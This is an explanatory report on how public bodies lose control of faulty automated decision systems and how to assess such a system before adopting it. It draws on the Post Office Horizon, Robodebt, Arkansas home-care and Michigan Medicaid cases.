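# How institutions lose control of automated systems that do not work as intended, and how to assess a system before adopting it

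## What it means for an institution to lose control of an automated system

An automated system is software that makes, recommends or triggers decisions about cases, such as who gets a benefit or which school takes a child. The public body or company that uses the system is responsible for those decisions, but an outside supplier often builds and maintains the software. Only a handful of US states operate their own eligibility systems for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, and most rely on contractors, according to CBS News' *Democrats demand tougher standards for companies running Medicaid systems*. An institution loses control of an automated system when the system goes wrong and the institution's staff cannot find the error, correct it or switch the system off.

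Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan who takes eight medications a day, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. The state refused her in September, giving the wrong income and stating that she was not disabled. When she phoned for help, she says, state workers "didn't know anything about" the programme she had applied to, which covers disabled people who work. She paid for her own medicines until January, when the state reversed its decision. Her lawyer thinks that the computer system, which the consulting firm Deloitte runs, failed to register her disability although the state already had the information, and so counted all of her earnings instead of half. The lawyer could not get a meeting with officials to learn the cause. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, an investigation by KFF Health News, reports that Deloitte and the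 state both deny any systemic fault.

### Four abilities

For an institution, control comes down to four abilities: seeing what the system does, recognising its errors, changing or stopping it, and repairing the harm. Michigan kept some of the last, since it did approve Noon in the end. But it repaired one case, after months of appeals and with a lawyer pushing, and nobody explained to her side what had gone wrong. (In AI safety, "loss of control" often means something else: an AI system acting beyond anyone's control.)

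Arkansas had its formula for allocating home care on paper, but the officials in charge did not understand it. In 2016 the state stopped having nurses decide how many hours of care a disabled person should get and gave the decision to an algorithm. The algorithm sorts about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments into categories, each with a number of hours attached. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. By her account in The Verge's *A healthcare algorithm started cutting care, and no one knew why*, neither she nor the assessor who typed in her answers seemed to understand the cut. The printed algorithm fills about 20 pages, and the director of the state division in charge and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas,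 whose lawyers sued the state.

Arkansas defended the change as a way to end favouritism and said many people's hours had gone up. Legal Aid complained that the agency had released no data on who gained and who lost, so nobody outside could check. In May 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the formula, which then covered about 8,000 people, because the state had given too little public notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the formula was any good.

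An institution can manage with a partial understanding of an automated system if it has an independent way to tell right results from wrong ones. Brant Fries, the professor who heads InterRAI, the non-profit research group that designed the Arkansas tool, doubts that an institution needs to understand the mechanism at all. "My washing machine isn't simple," he says in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, his university institute's extract from the Verge article. The comparison holds only in part, because the owner of a washing machine can see from a dirty shirt that it has failed, whereas Arkansas had just lost its independent check by removing the nurses' discretion. Fries recommends leaving people some room to adjust the results, and he says that Arkansas officials did not listen to his advice.

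An institution can miss an automated system's errors even when it has full authority to check for them, as happened in Gothenburg, Sweden. In spring 2020 the city first used an algorithm to assign children to schools. Swedish legal practice requires a city that ranks children by distance to use the walking or cycling route. The software measured straight lines instead, and it assigned hundreds of children to schools on the other side of the large river that runs through the city. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and parent who sued the city, describes the case in a chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025). The city's auditors found that the school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software developers, and had made only a few spot checks before issuing the decisions. The person who formally made the decisions had not seen them.

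A wrong placement is also hard to spot on its own, because each child's place depends on every other child's. A single decision can look reasonable and still differ from the one that correct code would have produced. The auditors confirmed the errors a year later. By then, the authority had offered to put things right for the 450 children with schools more than eight kilometres away. Although Gothenburg could now recognise its errors, it had not regained the ability to repair them, and it never corrected most of the other wrong placements.

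A state can also know what it wants changed but have to wait for it. *Errors in Deloitte-run Medicaid systems can cost millions, take years to fix*, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reports that contracts for Deloitte-run eligibility systems cap the yearly number of hours or updates, so states choose which fixes come first. Deloitte estimated that 35 change requests for Georgia's system in 2023 would take more than 104,000 hours, about 50 years of work for one person. Georgia says that many of these changes served new policies and business needs, so the estimate shows how slow and costly changes are but is not a count of errors. A Deloitte executive says he knows of no client whose need went unmet.

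### Four kinds of system, and three statistical terms

All the problems described so far came from **rule-based systems**, software that follows rules people wrote. Benefit offices commonly use them, for example to refuse an application when income exceeds a limit. Anyone with access can in principle trace a decision to a rule, but a faulty rule repeats its error in every case it applies to. In the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, and as one result the state denied Medicaid to pregnant women. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) adds that thousands of intersecting rules can be more than a person can follow, even when each rule is understandable.

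A **predictive model** scores cases by how closely they resemble past ones. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish two types of predictive model because auditors can examine them in different ways. Experts can read the Allegheny model's coefficients and see which facts raise a score. With a deep neural network, they can only feed in cases and study the outputs.

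A **general-purpose model**, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, is trained broadly and can be used for many tasks. New York City used one in its MyCity chatbot to advise business owners, and the chatbot wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An outside supplier holds the training data and the model's design, and Rystrøm and colleagues warn that buyers may be tempted to trust the supplier's general test scores instead of testing the model on the local task.

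An **AI agent** is a general-purpose model with tools and permission to take several steps on its own. Estonia is developing its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction, so that it can query public databases while handling a citizen's request. Checking an agent's answers one at a time is not enough, because the harm may come from the sequence of actions. Staff also have to be able to intervene while the agent is running.

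A false positive is a case that a system flags wrongly. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Michigan's MIDAS system produced more than 20,000 of them when it accused people of unemployment fraud. One man had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. The base rate is the share of all cases that truly have the feature the system looks for, such as the share of claimants who commit fraud. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the system flagged correctly. It tends to be low when the base rate is low, even if the system makes few errors overall.

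### What "does not work" can mean

Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of a working system and find each inadequate. Defining it as fitness for the intended use overlooks uses that are impossible. Requiring it to meet the supplier's claims is too weak, since the supplier may have chosen specifications that do not solve the buyer's problem. Requiring it to meet the expectations of everyone with a stake is too broad, since that includes most of AI ethics. They therefore started from failures, using a database of more than 800 incidents that journalism professionals had helped to compile. They kept 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was presented as AI or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm, and sorted them into four classes. Because incidents had to attract attention to enter the database, the classes show how systems fail but not how often.

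Some automated systems fail because their task is impossible. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to infer criminality from a person's face. Better engineering would not help, because nothing in a face indicates a propensity to commit crime. Other systems fail because they lack the necessary data. Predictive policing would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but police records partly reflect where officers patrol and which victims report.

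Engineering failures arise while people design and build the system. After the BBC exposed organised cheating in English exams for international students in 2014, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to check the recordings. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts for the two sides later estimated error rates from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues think the system was designed to prioritise catching cheats over protecting the innocent, though they say they cannot be sure how ETS tuned the model. The appeals do not establish the model's precision either, because 3,600 of 12,500 people won but only a fraction of them did so by disproving the accusation.

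Automated systems fail after deployment when real use differs from what the designers planned for. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial-recognition searches, which greatly raised the chance of false matches. The department would have learned little about how well the system worked in its own searches from a test that used good photographs.

The remaining class is false or overstated claims. ScaleFactor, a start-up, sold small businesses software that it said could replace their accountants. Former employees said that dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors. After a civil-liberties group found that Amazon's facial-recognition product falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But it had promoted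 the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it had not known that it needed to change the default.

This taxonomy mostly covers failures in the product. Raji and colleagues set aside failures in the surrounding organisation, except that they count a missing appeals process as an engineering failure. Around 2011, Idaho built its own formula for disability support, without an outside supplier, from data so poor that the developers threw out two-thirds of the records. The bad data made the resulting cuts wrong, and the cuts lasted because the people who heard appeals would answer, "It's beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result."

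### Wrong code and wrong instructions

A specification states what the software should do. A system can fail by departing from a sound specification or by following a bad one. Colorado's 900 rules departed from the policy they should have carried out, and the British Post Office's Horizon software reported cash shortfalls that did not exist. Australia's Robodebt scheme followed a bad specification, calculating welfare debts by the unlawful method that officials had chosen. Gothenburg's system probably followed a bad specification too. The developers warned the authority about the straight-line distances, which suggests that they knew what the code did and that the instruction was at fault.

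The difference between a software error and a bad specification matters to a buyer because the usual acceptance test compares the software with its specification. Software that correctly implements a bad rule will pass, so somebody also has to check the specification against the law and real cases. The difference also determines who pays for the correction, which gives the parties reason to disagree about it. Deloitte stresses that the eligibility systems belong to the states and follow "their unique specifications". In January 2025 Michigan had its system changed after advocates complained that disabled people were being placed in a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. The system now has to evaluate every other form of coverage first. The state's spokesperson told KFF Health News that the change was "not to correct system errors".

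### Function before fairness

Raji and colleagues argue that the question of whether a system works comes before the question of whether it is fair. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Much of the work on fairness leaves out the first question. Auditors of hiring software, for example, check whether each protected group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Software that chose applicants at random would probably pass this test, but auditors rarely check whether the scores predict anything about job performance.

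The order of the two questions is right, but the paper's own examples show that they overlap. Facial recognition has failed more often on darker-skinned women, so a system can work on average and still fail for a particular group. A test of whether a system works therefore has to report results for each group. People can also disagree about what counts as working. A benefits office that wants to spend less and a claimant who needs care will set different targets, and measuring accuracy cannot settle which target the institution should have.

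### The steps of a suitability assessment

A suitability assessment checks, before deployment, whether a system is fit for a specific task in a specific institution. The steps run in the order below because failing an early step makes the later ones pointless. For each step, the institution decides in advance which result would halt deployment. The assessment also includes plans for launch, monitoring and repair, which the institution carries out later.

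1. Decide whether software can do the task at all, and whether the law allows it to.
2. Get evidence from the supplier that the system works, and put the rights to inspect, correct and leave it into the contract.
3. Test the system on the institution's own cases, including a shadow run, in which it processes real cases but its outputs have no effect. General-purpose models and AI agents need extra tests at this stage.
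4. Design human review that catches errors in spite of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.
5. Launch in stages, with stop criteria: measured results, fixed in advance, at which the institution suspends the system.
6. Monitor the system in use, stop it when it meets a criterion, and repair the harm in every case the error reached, including those of people who never complained.

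## How control passes from the institution to the system and its supplier

An institution usually loses control of an automated system in stages, each of which makes the next more likely. The supplier comes to know the system better than the institution does. The institution loses its own experts and manual procedures, and staff begin to assume that the outputs are correct and blame reported errors on users. Meanwhile, more and more past decisions rest on the outputs, which makes it harder to admit a defect, and responsibility becomes so divided that nobody can order a correction.

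The British Post Office went through all of these stages with Horizon, its branch accounting system. The case is unusually well documented because two High Court judgments, a Court of Appeal ruling and a public inquiry have dealt with it. The order of the stages is more logical than chronological. At the Post Office, several began within months of the launch and ran side by side for years.

### What Horizon did

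Most post offices in Britain are small shops whose owners, called postmasters, run the counter under contract. Between September 1999 and early 2002, the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu built and maintained, in all its branches. Horizon recorded every sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the postmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded the difference from the postmaster.

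Many of these shortfalls were not real. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show losses or gains that did not exist. The version that replaced it in 2010 had the same weakness.

Mr Justice Fraser, who heard the postmasters' case against the Post Office, described many of Horizon's bugs in his judgment of December 2019. One was named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. Terminals in the same branch sometimes failed to exchange their records, so one counter could accept a transfer of cash that another had already accepted, and the accounts recorded it twice. Another bug came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen froze while the branch was moving £8,000 to a smaller outlet, and each further press of the enter key recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded £32,000 in transfers,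 so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu then found 112 similar occurrences going back five years.

The Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 until the autumn of 2013, and public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland did the same. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Categories of persons affected* estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted, though the chair says he cannot be precise. At least another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands more. Families attribute 13 suicides to the shortfalls shown by Horizon, and the inquiry considers a causal link a real possibility but makes no finding on it.

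### The supplier holds the knowledge

Fujitsu's engineers kept a Known Error Log, a database of faults and workarounds. When the postmasters' lawyers asked for it, the Post Office questioned whether it existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and outside the Post Office's control. Fujitsu also held each branch's full transaction records. The Post Office had to request them, and its contract covered only a limited number of requests each year. An investigator who wanted to know whether a shortfall was real therefore had to use part of that annual allowance.

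The Post Office was also wrong about who could change the accounts. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's records without the postmaster's knowledge, and that in the first version of Horizon an inserted transaction could look as if the postmaster had made it. Postmasters had suspected this for years. As late as 2015, the Post Office publicly denied that this was possible, even though Deloitte had told it in 2014 that Fujitsu staff with high-level privileges had such access. The denial mattered in criminal cases because it let prosecutors dismiss the most obvious innocent explanation, that someone other than the postmaster had altered the figures.

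Staff can recognize this stage by seeing what happens when a caseworker asks why the system produced a certain figure. If no colleague can answer and the question goes to the supplier as a support ticket, knowledge of how the system works has already passed to the supplier. It is a worse sign if staff stop asking because tickets cost money.

### The independent check disappears

Before Horizon, most postmasters did their accounts on paper and could check them line by line for mistakes. Horizon replaced the paper accounts and let postmasters view each of their transactions for only a few weeks. In 2005 the Post Office also removed the local suspense account, where a branch could set aside a disputed sum while somebody looked into it.

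Post Office auditors still visited branches, counted the cash and compared it with the figure Horizon gave. This could expose a postmaster who had taken money but not an error in Horizon, because the auditors relied on Horizon for the figure they needed to check. Arkansas lost a check on its system in a similar way when it ended nurses' discretion over home-care hours.

Institutions tend not to notice this loss of control because it looks like efficiency. They drop the manual procedure first, since running two methods is wasteful, and the people who knew it retire or move on. To find out how much control it has lost, an institution can ask staff to work out the results of ten recent cases without the system. If they cannot, or can check a result only by running the software again, the institution cannot recognise a wrong result.

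### Staff and courts presume that the output is correct

People had nothing to compare Horizon's figure with, so they came to treat it as fact. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that in every prosecution across the United Kingdom, the prosecutor asserted, openly or by implication, that the data was wholly reliable. The Post Office made the same assertion whenever it held postmasters liable under their contracts. Automation bias probably played a part, but the law also favoured the Post Office.

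English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from the data people type in. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

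The Callendar Square bug fits neither half of that description. The postmaster had entered the correct data, and the only visible result was a shortfall that looked the same as theft.

In principle the presumption is weak, because a defendant only has to raise some evidence of a malfunction and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But the evidence was in Fujitsu's error log and in transaction records that the defendant could not see. Harjinder Butoy denied stealing about £206,000, but a jury convicted him on 10 of 11 counts in September 2008, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Case Illustrations*. Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Bridlington, blamed computer problems for a £35,000 shortfall and refused to pay. The Post Office sued him, spent over £300,000 on the case and bankrupted him, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained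 everything you need to know*.

Many cases ended before a court could examine the software. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry thinks it very likely that prosecutors charged many people with both theft and false accounting. Defence lawyers had good reason to advise pleading guilty to false accounting, which meant admitting to signing off incorrect figures, because that plea would probably avoid the prison sentence that a theft conviction would probably bring. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting and repaid about £36,000 that she had never taken. A rule about trial evidence therefore also affects defendants who plead guilty, because it determines how strong the case against them looks before trial.

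The presumption was not the only cause of the convictions. Section 69 was fairly easy to satisfy, since a certificate from someone responsible for operating the computer could be enough, and in these cases that person would probably have worked for Fujitsu. Prosecutors also still had a duty of disclosure under the presumption. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. The presumption had made those failures harder to discover.

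Reform has been slow. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed that anyone who relies on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors and the records of how its operator manages changes and security. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption for criminal cases. The ministry suggested excluding routine material, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, from any change, so that courts would not need proof that each device worked. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law.

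Signs of this stage appear in an institution's files before they appear in court. The system's printout becomes the only evidence in a case, and nobody asks for a bank record, a witness or a second count. Letters to the people affected state the system's result as a fact ("you owe"), though earlier letters reported it as a finding that people could dispute.

### Complaints become user errors

Postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as they received it. Their complaints grew louder over the years, but the Post Office resisted them throughout. Horizon's design contributed to this resistance because it had no button for disputing a shortfall. At the end of an accounting period, postmasters could only choose on screen to pay the sum at once or accept it as a debt to settle later. Those who disagreed had to phone a helpline, and many recall being told that nobody else was having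 such problems. Hamilton says a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled in front of her when she followed the helpline's instructions. Castleton says he phoned the helpline 91 times.

Fujitsu's staff knew that some of these callers were right. In February 2006 one of its support engineers wrote that the Callendar Square bug "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Each affected postmaster saw a single unexplained loss, so only Fujitsu, and the Post Office if it had asked, could see that the losses had a common cause.

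The demand for payment also hid the errors, because some postmasters made the accounts balance by covering shortfalls with their savings or money borrowed from relatives. An institution has little financial reason to look for system errors that bring it money. The law firm Freeths says in *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) that the Post Office gained millions of pounds from these payments and noted the profit without asking why it had arisen.

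Complaint codes can show signs of this stage. If the helpdesk can close a call as "user error" or "training need" but has no code for a suspected system fault, the system will look reliable in its statistics whatever callers report. Staff may also notice that they are giving people in different places the same advice for the same odd problem, though no one is counting the cases.

### Admitting a defect becomes expensive

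If the Post Office had admitted a bug in Horizon at the launch, it would have had to fix the software and pay some refunds. A few years later, admitting one would also have cast doubt on bankruptcies and prison sentences, and the consequences grew with every case the Post Office won.

The Post Office had an early warning about Horizon when an independent expert found faults in it during a dispute with Julie Wolstenholme, a postmaster in Cleveleys. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office paid her to settle and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement around the time it was taking Castleton to court.

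In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior accounting manager at the Post Office, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He later told the inquiry that his superior had asked him for reasons to be confident in the system, not a balanced review. In the report he warned against commissioning an independent investigation, because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and any sign that it doubted its own system could halt current prosecutions and raise questions about past ones.

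That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met about a new bug, the receipts and payments mismatch, which affected about 60 branches. Their notes list the risks of disclosing it. Branches might lose confidence in Horizon, disclosure might affect court cases in which postmasters were disputing Horizon data, and others might blame Horizon for future discrepancies. In the same weeks, Seema Misra, a postmaster in Surrey, stood trial for theft on Horizon evidence. The jury convicted her and she went to prison.

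In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for its prosecutions had known of bugs and had not told the courts. The Post Office soon stopped prosecuting on Horizon data, but it did not show the advice to the people it had already convicted, who learned of it only in 2020. According to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*, the Post Office closed the working group overseeing an outside investigation of Horizon in March 2015, a day before a potentially damaging report. It then spent £100 million of public money fighting the postmasters' lawsuit.

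These documents show how this stage appears to people inside the institution. Lawyers and press officers join meetings about software faults, and the discussion moves from how many people a fault has harmed to who needs to know about it. Someone argues against a review because of what it might find. That argument tells staff that the institution now considers it too damaging to recognise its errors.

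### Nobody can order a correction

A postmaster with a false shortfall could call the Post Office's helpdesk for business questions or Fujitsu's for technical faults, and each could pass the caller to the other. Fujitsu could correct the code but had no say over whether the Post Office pursued the debt, and the Post Office investigators who could drop a case could not examine the code. Courts relied on the Post Office's assurance that the system worked, which was itself based on Fujitsu's assurance.

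The government owned the Post Office but left its operations to the company. In 2010 Ed Davey, then the minister responsible, at first declined to meet Alan Bates, the former postmaster who led the campaign, because the department regarded Horizon as an operational and contractual matter for the company. Everyone involved could say that somebody else was better placed to act. Disabled Medicaid applicants in Michigan faced a similar problem on a smaller scale when the state and Deloitte both denied any systemic fault.

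An insider can test whether the institution still controls the system by asking who could order its output set aside tomorrow for everyone a suspected fault might affect. At this stage, each person asked will name a different department or the supplier, and the supplier will name the institution.

### The judgments, the inquiry and where things stand

The Post Office would not correct itself, so about 555 postmasters sued it as a group. In March 2019 Fraser ruled largely in their favour on their contracts, and in December he ruled on the software. Experts for both sides had agreed that between 12 and 29 distinct bugs had left lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to maintaining that the earth is flat. The parties had by then settled for £57.75 million,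 but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £12 million. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and Scotland passed its own law.

Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, says that a number of Post Office employees, senior and junior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could produce false losses. It says that a number of employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office did know this about the second version. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry cannot rule on criminal or civil liability.

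Volume 1 mainly covers the harm and the compensation, and leaves the evidence for these findings to later volumes, which had not appeared by mid-November 2026. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he would publish the five remaining volumes together and was still some months from finishing. He first has to send warning letters to the people he criticises and consider their replies, so the findings about individuals could still change. In a separate investigation, police were focusing on 15 suspects at the end of November, according to a BBC headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

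Compensation now far exceeds the 2019 settlement. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. People with convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply.

Fujitsu told a parliamentary committee in January 2024 that it was "morally obligated" to contribute. More than two years later it had paid nothing towards these costs, Computer Weekly reported. It does share the funding of a restorative justice programme that began in May 2026, according to a letter to the Business and Trade Committee (2026). A minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Fujitsu's figure would follow the inquiry's final volume and that the government had pressed for an interim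 payment, according to Hansard's *Fujitsu* (2026). The delay in the inquiry has therefore also delayed Fujitsu's contribution.

The Post Office still depends on Horizon a quarter of a century after its launch, despite knowing what went wrong. It has used a third version since 2017, which Fraser thought far more robust, but the inquiry warned in 2025 that newer evidence may not wholly support this view. Attempts to replace the system have failed at great expense, and each delay has brought Fujitsu further contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds. In June 2026 part of the replacement contract was still unsigned, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

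### Why institutions hand over what they need to know

In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that public bodies can hand policy decisions to suppliers when they buy software. A public body normally has to consult, give reasons and keep a record when it designs a rule, but when it buys software it follows purchasing rules about price and fair competition between bidders. The software's design still settles policy questions, such as which kind of error matters more, and in practice the supplier decides them. Mulligan and Bamberger write about machine learning in American government, but their point also applies to older software. Horizon, for instance, had no dispute button. This looked like a matter of screen layout, but it set a policy about who bears risk by putting the burden of an unexplained loss on the postmaster.

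American legislatures give agencies wide powers because the agencies are supposed to have expertise and to adapt to new circumstances. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that an agency gives up the justification for those powers when it hands its judgement to software it cannot explain. The Arkansas officials who could not explain their own care formula are an example. The argument fits Horizon less well, because the Post Office never had much software expertise to lose. It instead gave up the more ordinary ability to establish whether money was missing from a shop.

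In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (2020), Juho Pääkkönen and colleagues use the work of the French sociologist Michel Crozier to examine who gains power when an institution loses it. Crozier studied a factory in which strict rules governed everything except machine breakdowns. The maintenance workers were the only people who could deal with breakdowns, so they held more power than their rank suggested. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that algorithms, like such rules, move discretion rather than abolish it, and that it goes wherever people remain uncertain about how the algorithm behaves. In Horizon's case, it went to Fujitsu's support desk and the Post Office managers who decided whether to issue a correction. Postmasters, who knew most about their own tills, had almost no discretion left.

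This last account is the most useful for a buyer because it suggests asking, before signing, who will decide when the system meets a case it cannot handle, and whether that person will be able to see enough to decide well. Pääkkönen and colleagues recommend finding these points of uncertainty and deliberately giving people room to act there. None of the three works measures how often institutions lose control in this way. They explain a pattern in known failures, and successful purchases might show some of the same features.

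### Was it the software or the management?

Many people who have studied Horizon would object to calling it a software failure. They would say that all large systems have bugs, and that a series of decisions by managers, investigators and lawyers ruined the postmasters. The Post Office's chair takes roughly this view in his response to Volume 1 (Post Office, 2025). "Lots of people made choices over two decades," he said, and the organisation did not listen to postmasters. Freeths also trace the disaster to corporate governance.

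Much of the evidence supports them. Fujitsu's engineers found and understood several of the bugs, and the Post Office could correct a branch's accounts when it accepted that they were wrong. The Post Office itself decided to demand payment without investigating and to withhold a barrister's advice from people with convictions. Capture, a program that some branches used between 1992 and 2000, before Horizon, provides a rough comparison. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd) reports that the consulting firm Kroll concluded in 2024 that Capture was probably faulty too. The government now compensates postmasters who lost money through it. So the Post Office was already holding people liable on doubtful figures before Horizon reached its branches.

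But the software also caused problems beyond the bad decisions that managers would have made anyway. It produced the false losses and presented them in a form that outsiders could not distinguish from theft. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland had no commercial stake in Horizon's reputation, yet they too relied on its data, which bad faith inside the Post Office cannot explain. The design also removed the records and the suspense account that an honest postmaster might have used to show the mistake, and it left the decisive evidence with a supplier that had its own reasons to stay silent.

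The Horizon evidence therefore suggests that bugs and missing records made honest people look like thieves, and that management and the law let this continue long after the first warnings and end in prison sentences rather than refunds. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry accepts that some shortfalls did come from mistakes by postmasters or their staff, but the Post Office did not investigate enough of them at the time to tell which. Both the system and its management matter to a buyer, because better managers would have listened to the complaints but would still have needed Fujitsu's logs to find out which ones were true.

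## Deciding whether the task can and may be automated

An institution can drop a plan for an automated system most cheaply before it approaches a supplier, while the plan has cost only staff time. At this point it should answer four questions in writing:

1. What decision is it making, and which legal provision lets it decide in this way?
2. Do the available data measure the fact on which the decision turns?
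3. If the decision depends on a future event, can anyone predict that event well enough?
4. Would the system do better than the present process, and better than a simpler remedy?

Whoever approves the project has to see the answers, including the unwelcome ones. The officials who planned Australia's Robodebt scheme had advice that their method might be unlawful, and the proposal that went to ministers left that advice out.

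### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the department suspected that many reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the method. The software took a person's pay for the whole year from tax records, divided it evenly across the 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not show this, it demanded repayment.

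Some invented figures show what goes wrong. A student claims benefit for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and truthfully reports nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. Suppose that claimants may earn A$400 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. The software assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit, so it calculates that she received A$300 too much each time:

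13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$400) = A$3,900

She owes nothing, but a neighbour who claimed for the same 13 fortnights, earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid the income would owe A$3,900. Both have the same yearly income, so no calculation based on that total can distinguish between them.

Irregular earnings are common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

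### Legal authority

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on the income that a person "first earned, derived or received" in that fortnight. Officials had nevertheless used income averaging for more than 30 years without much trouble. They treated it as a last resort, after an experienced officer had asked employers and the claimant for details and still could not establish the fortnightly figures. Robodebt averaged income automatically whenever the claimant did not supply acceptable alternative information. According to passages of the inquiry's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, the planners expected to remove compliance officers from most cases, and the predicted savings depended on this.

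The people developing the scheme answered the legal question themselves. A minute of June 2014 stated that the legislation was "not a barrier" and that the only obstacle was departmental policy. In October a colleague in the same department reached the same view in a one-page analysis. But another department, the Department of Social Services, received advice that year that using averages to calculate entitlement might not comply with the legislation.

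In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned a possible need to change the law, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March did not explain that the department would use averaging or mention any legal obstacle. The committee approved it as a budget measure.

In July 2014 a lawyer at Human Services also raised concerns about the accuracy of the debt figures and suggested that letters refer to a possible debt without stating an amount. The official behind the proposal wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Other staff thought internal reviews and appeals would correct wrong debts, but an appeal corrects only the case of the person who appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected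 income averaging in many cases while the scheme continued.

After public criticism, the department paused the system in January 2017. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed using it. The department stopped raising debts based on averages alone only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method broke social security law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year.

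In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes remarks on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". Her recommendations include explaining legislative change more clearly in new policy proposals and genuinely consulting frontline staff while a programme is being designed.

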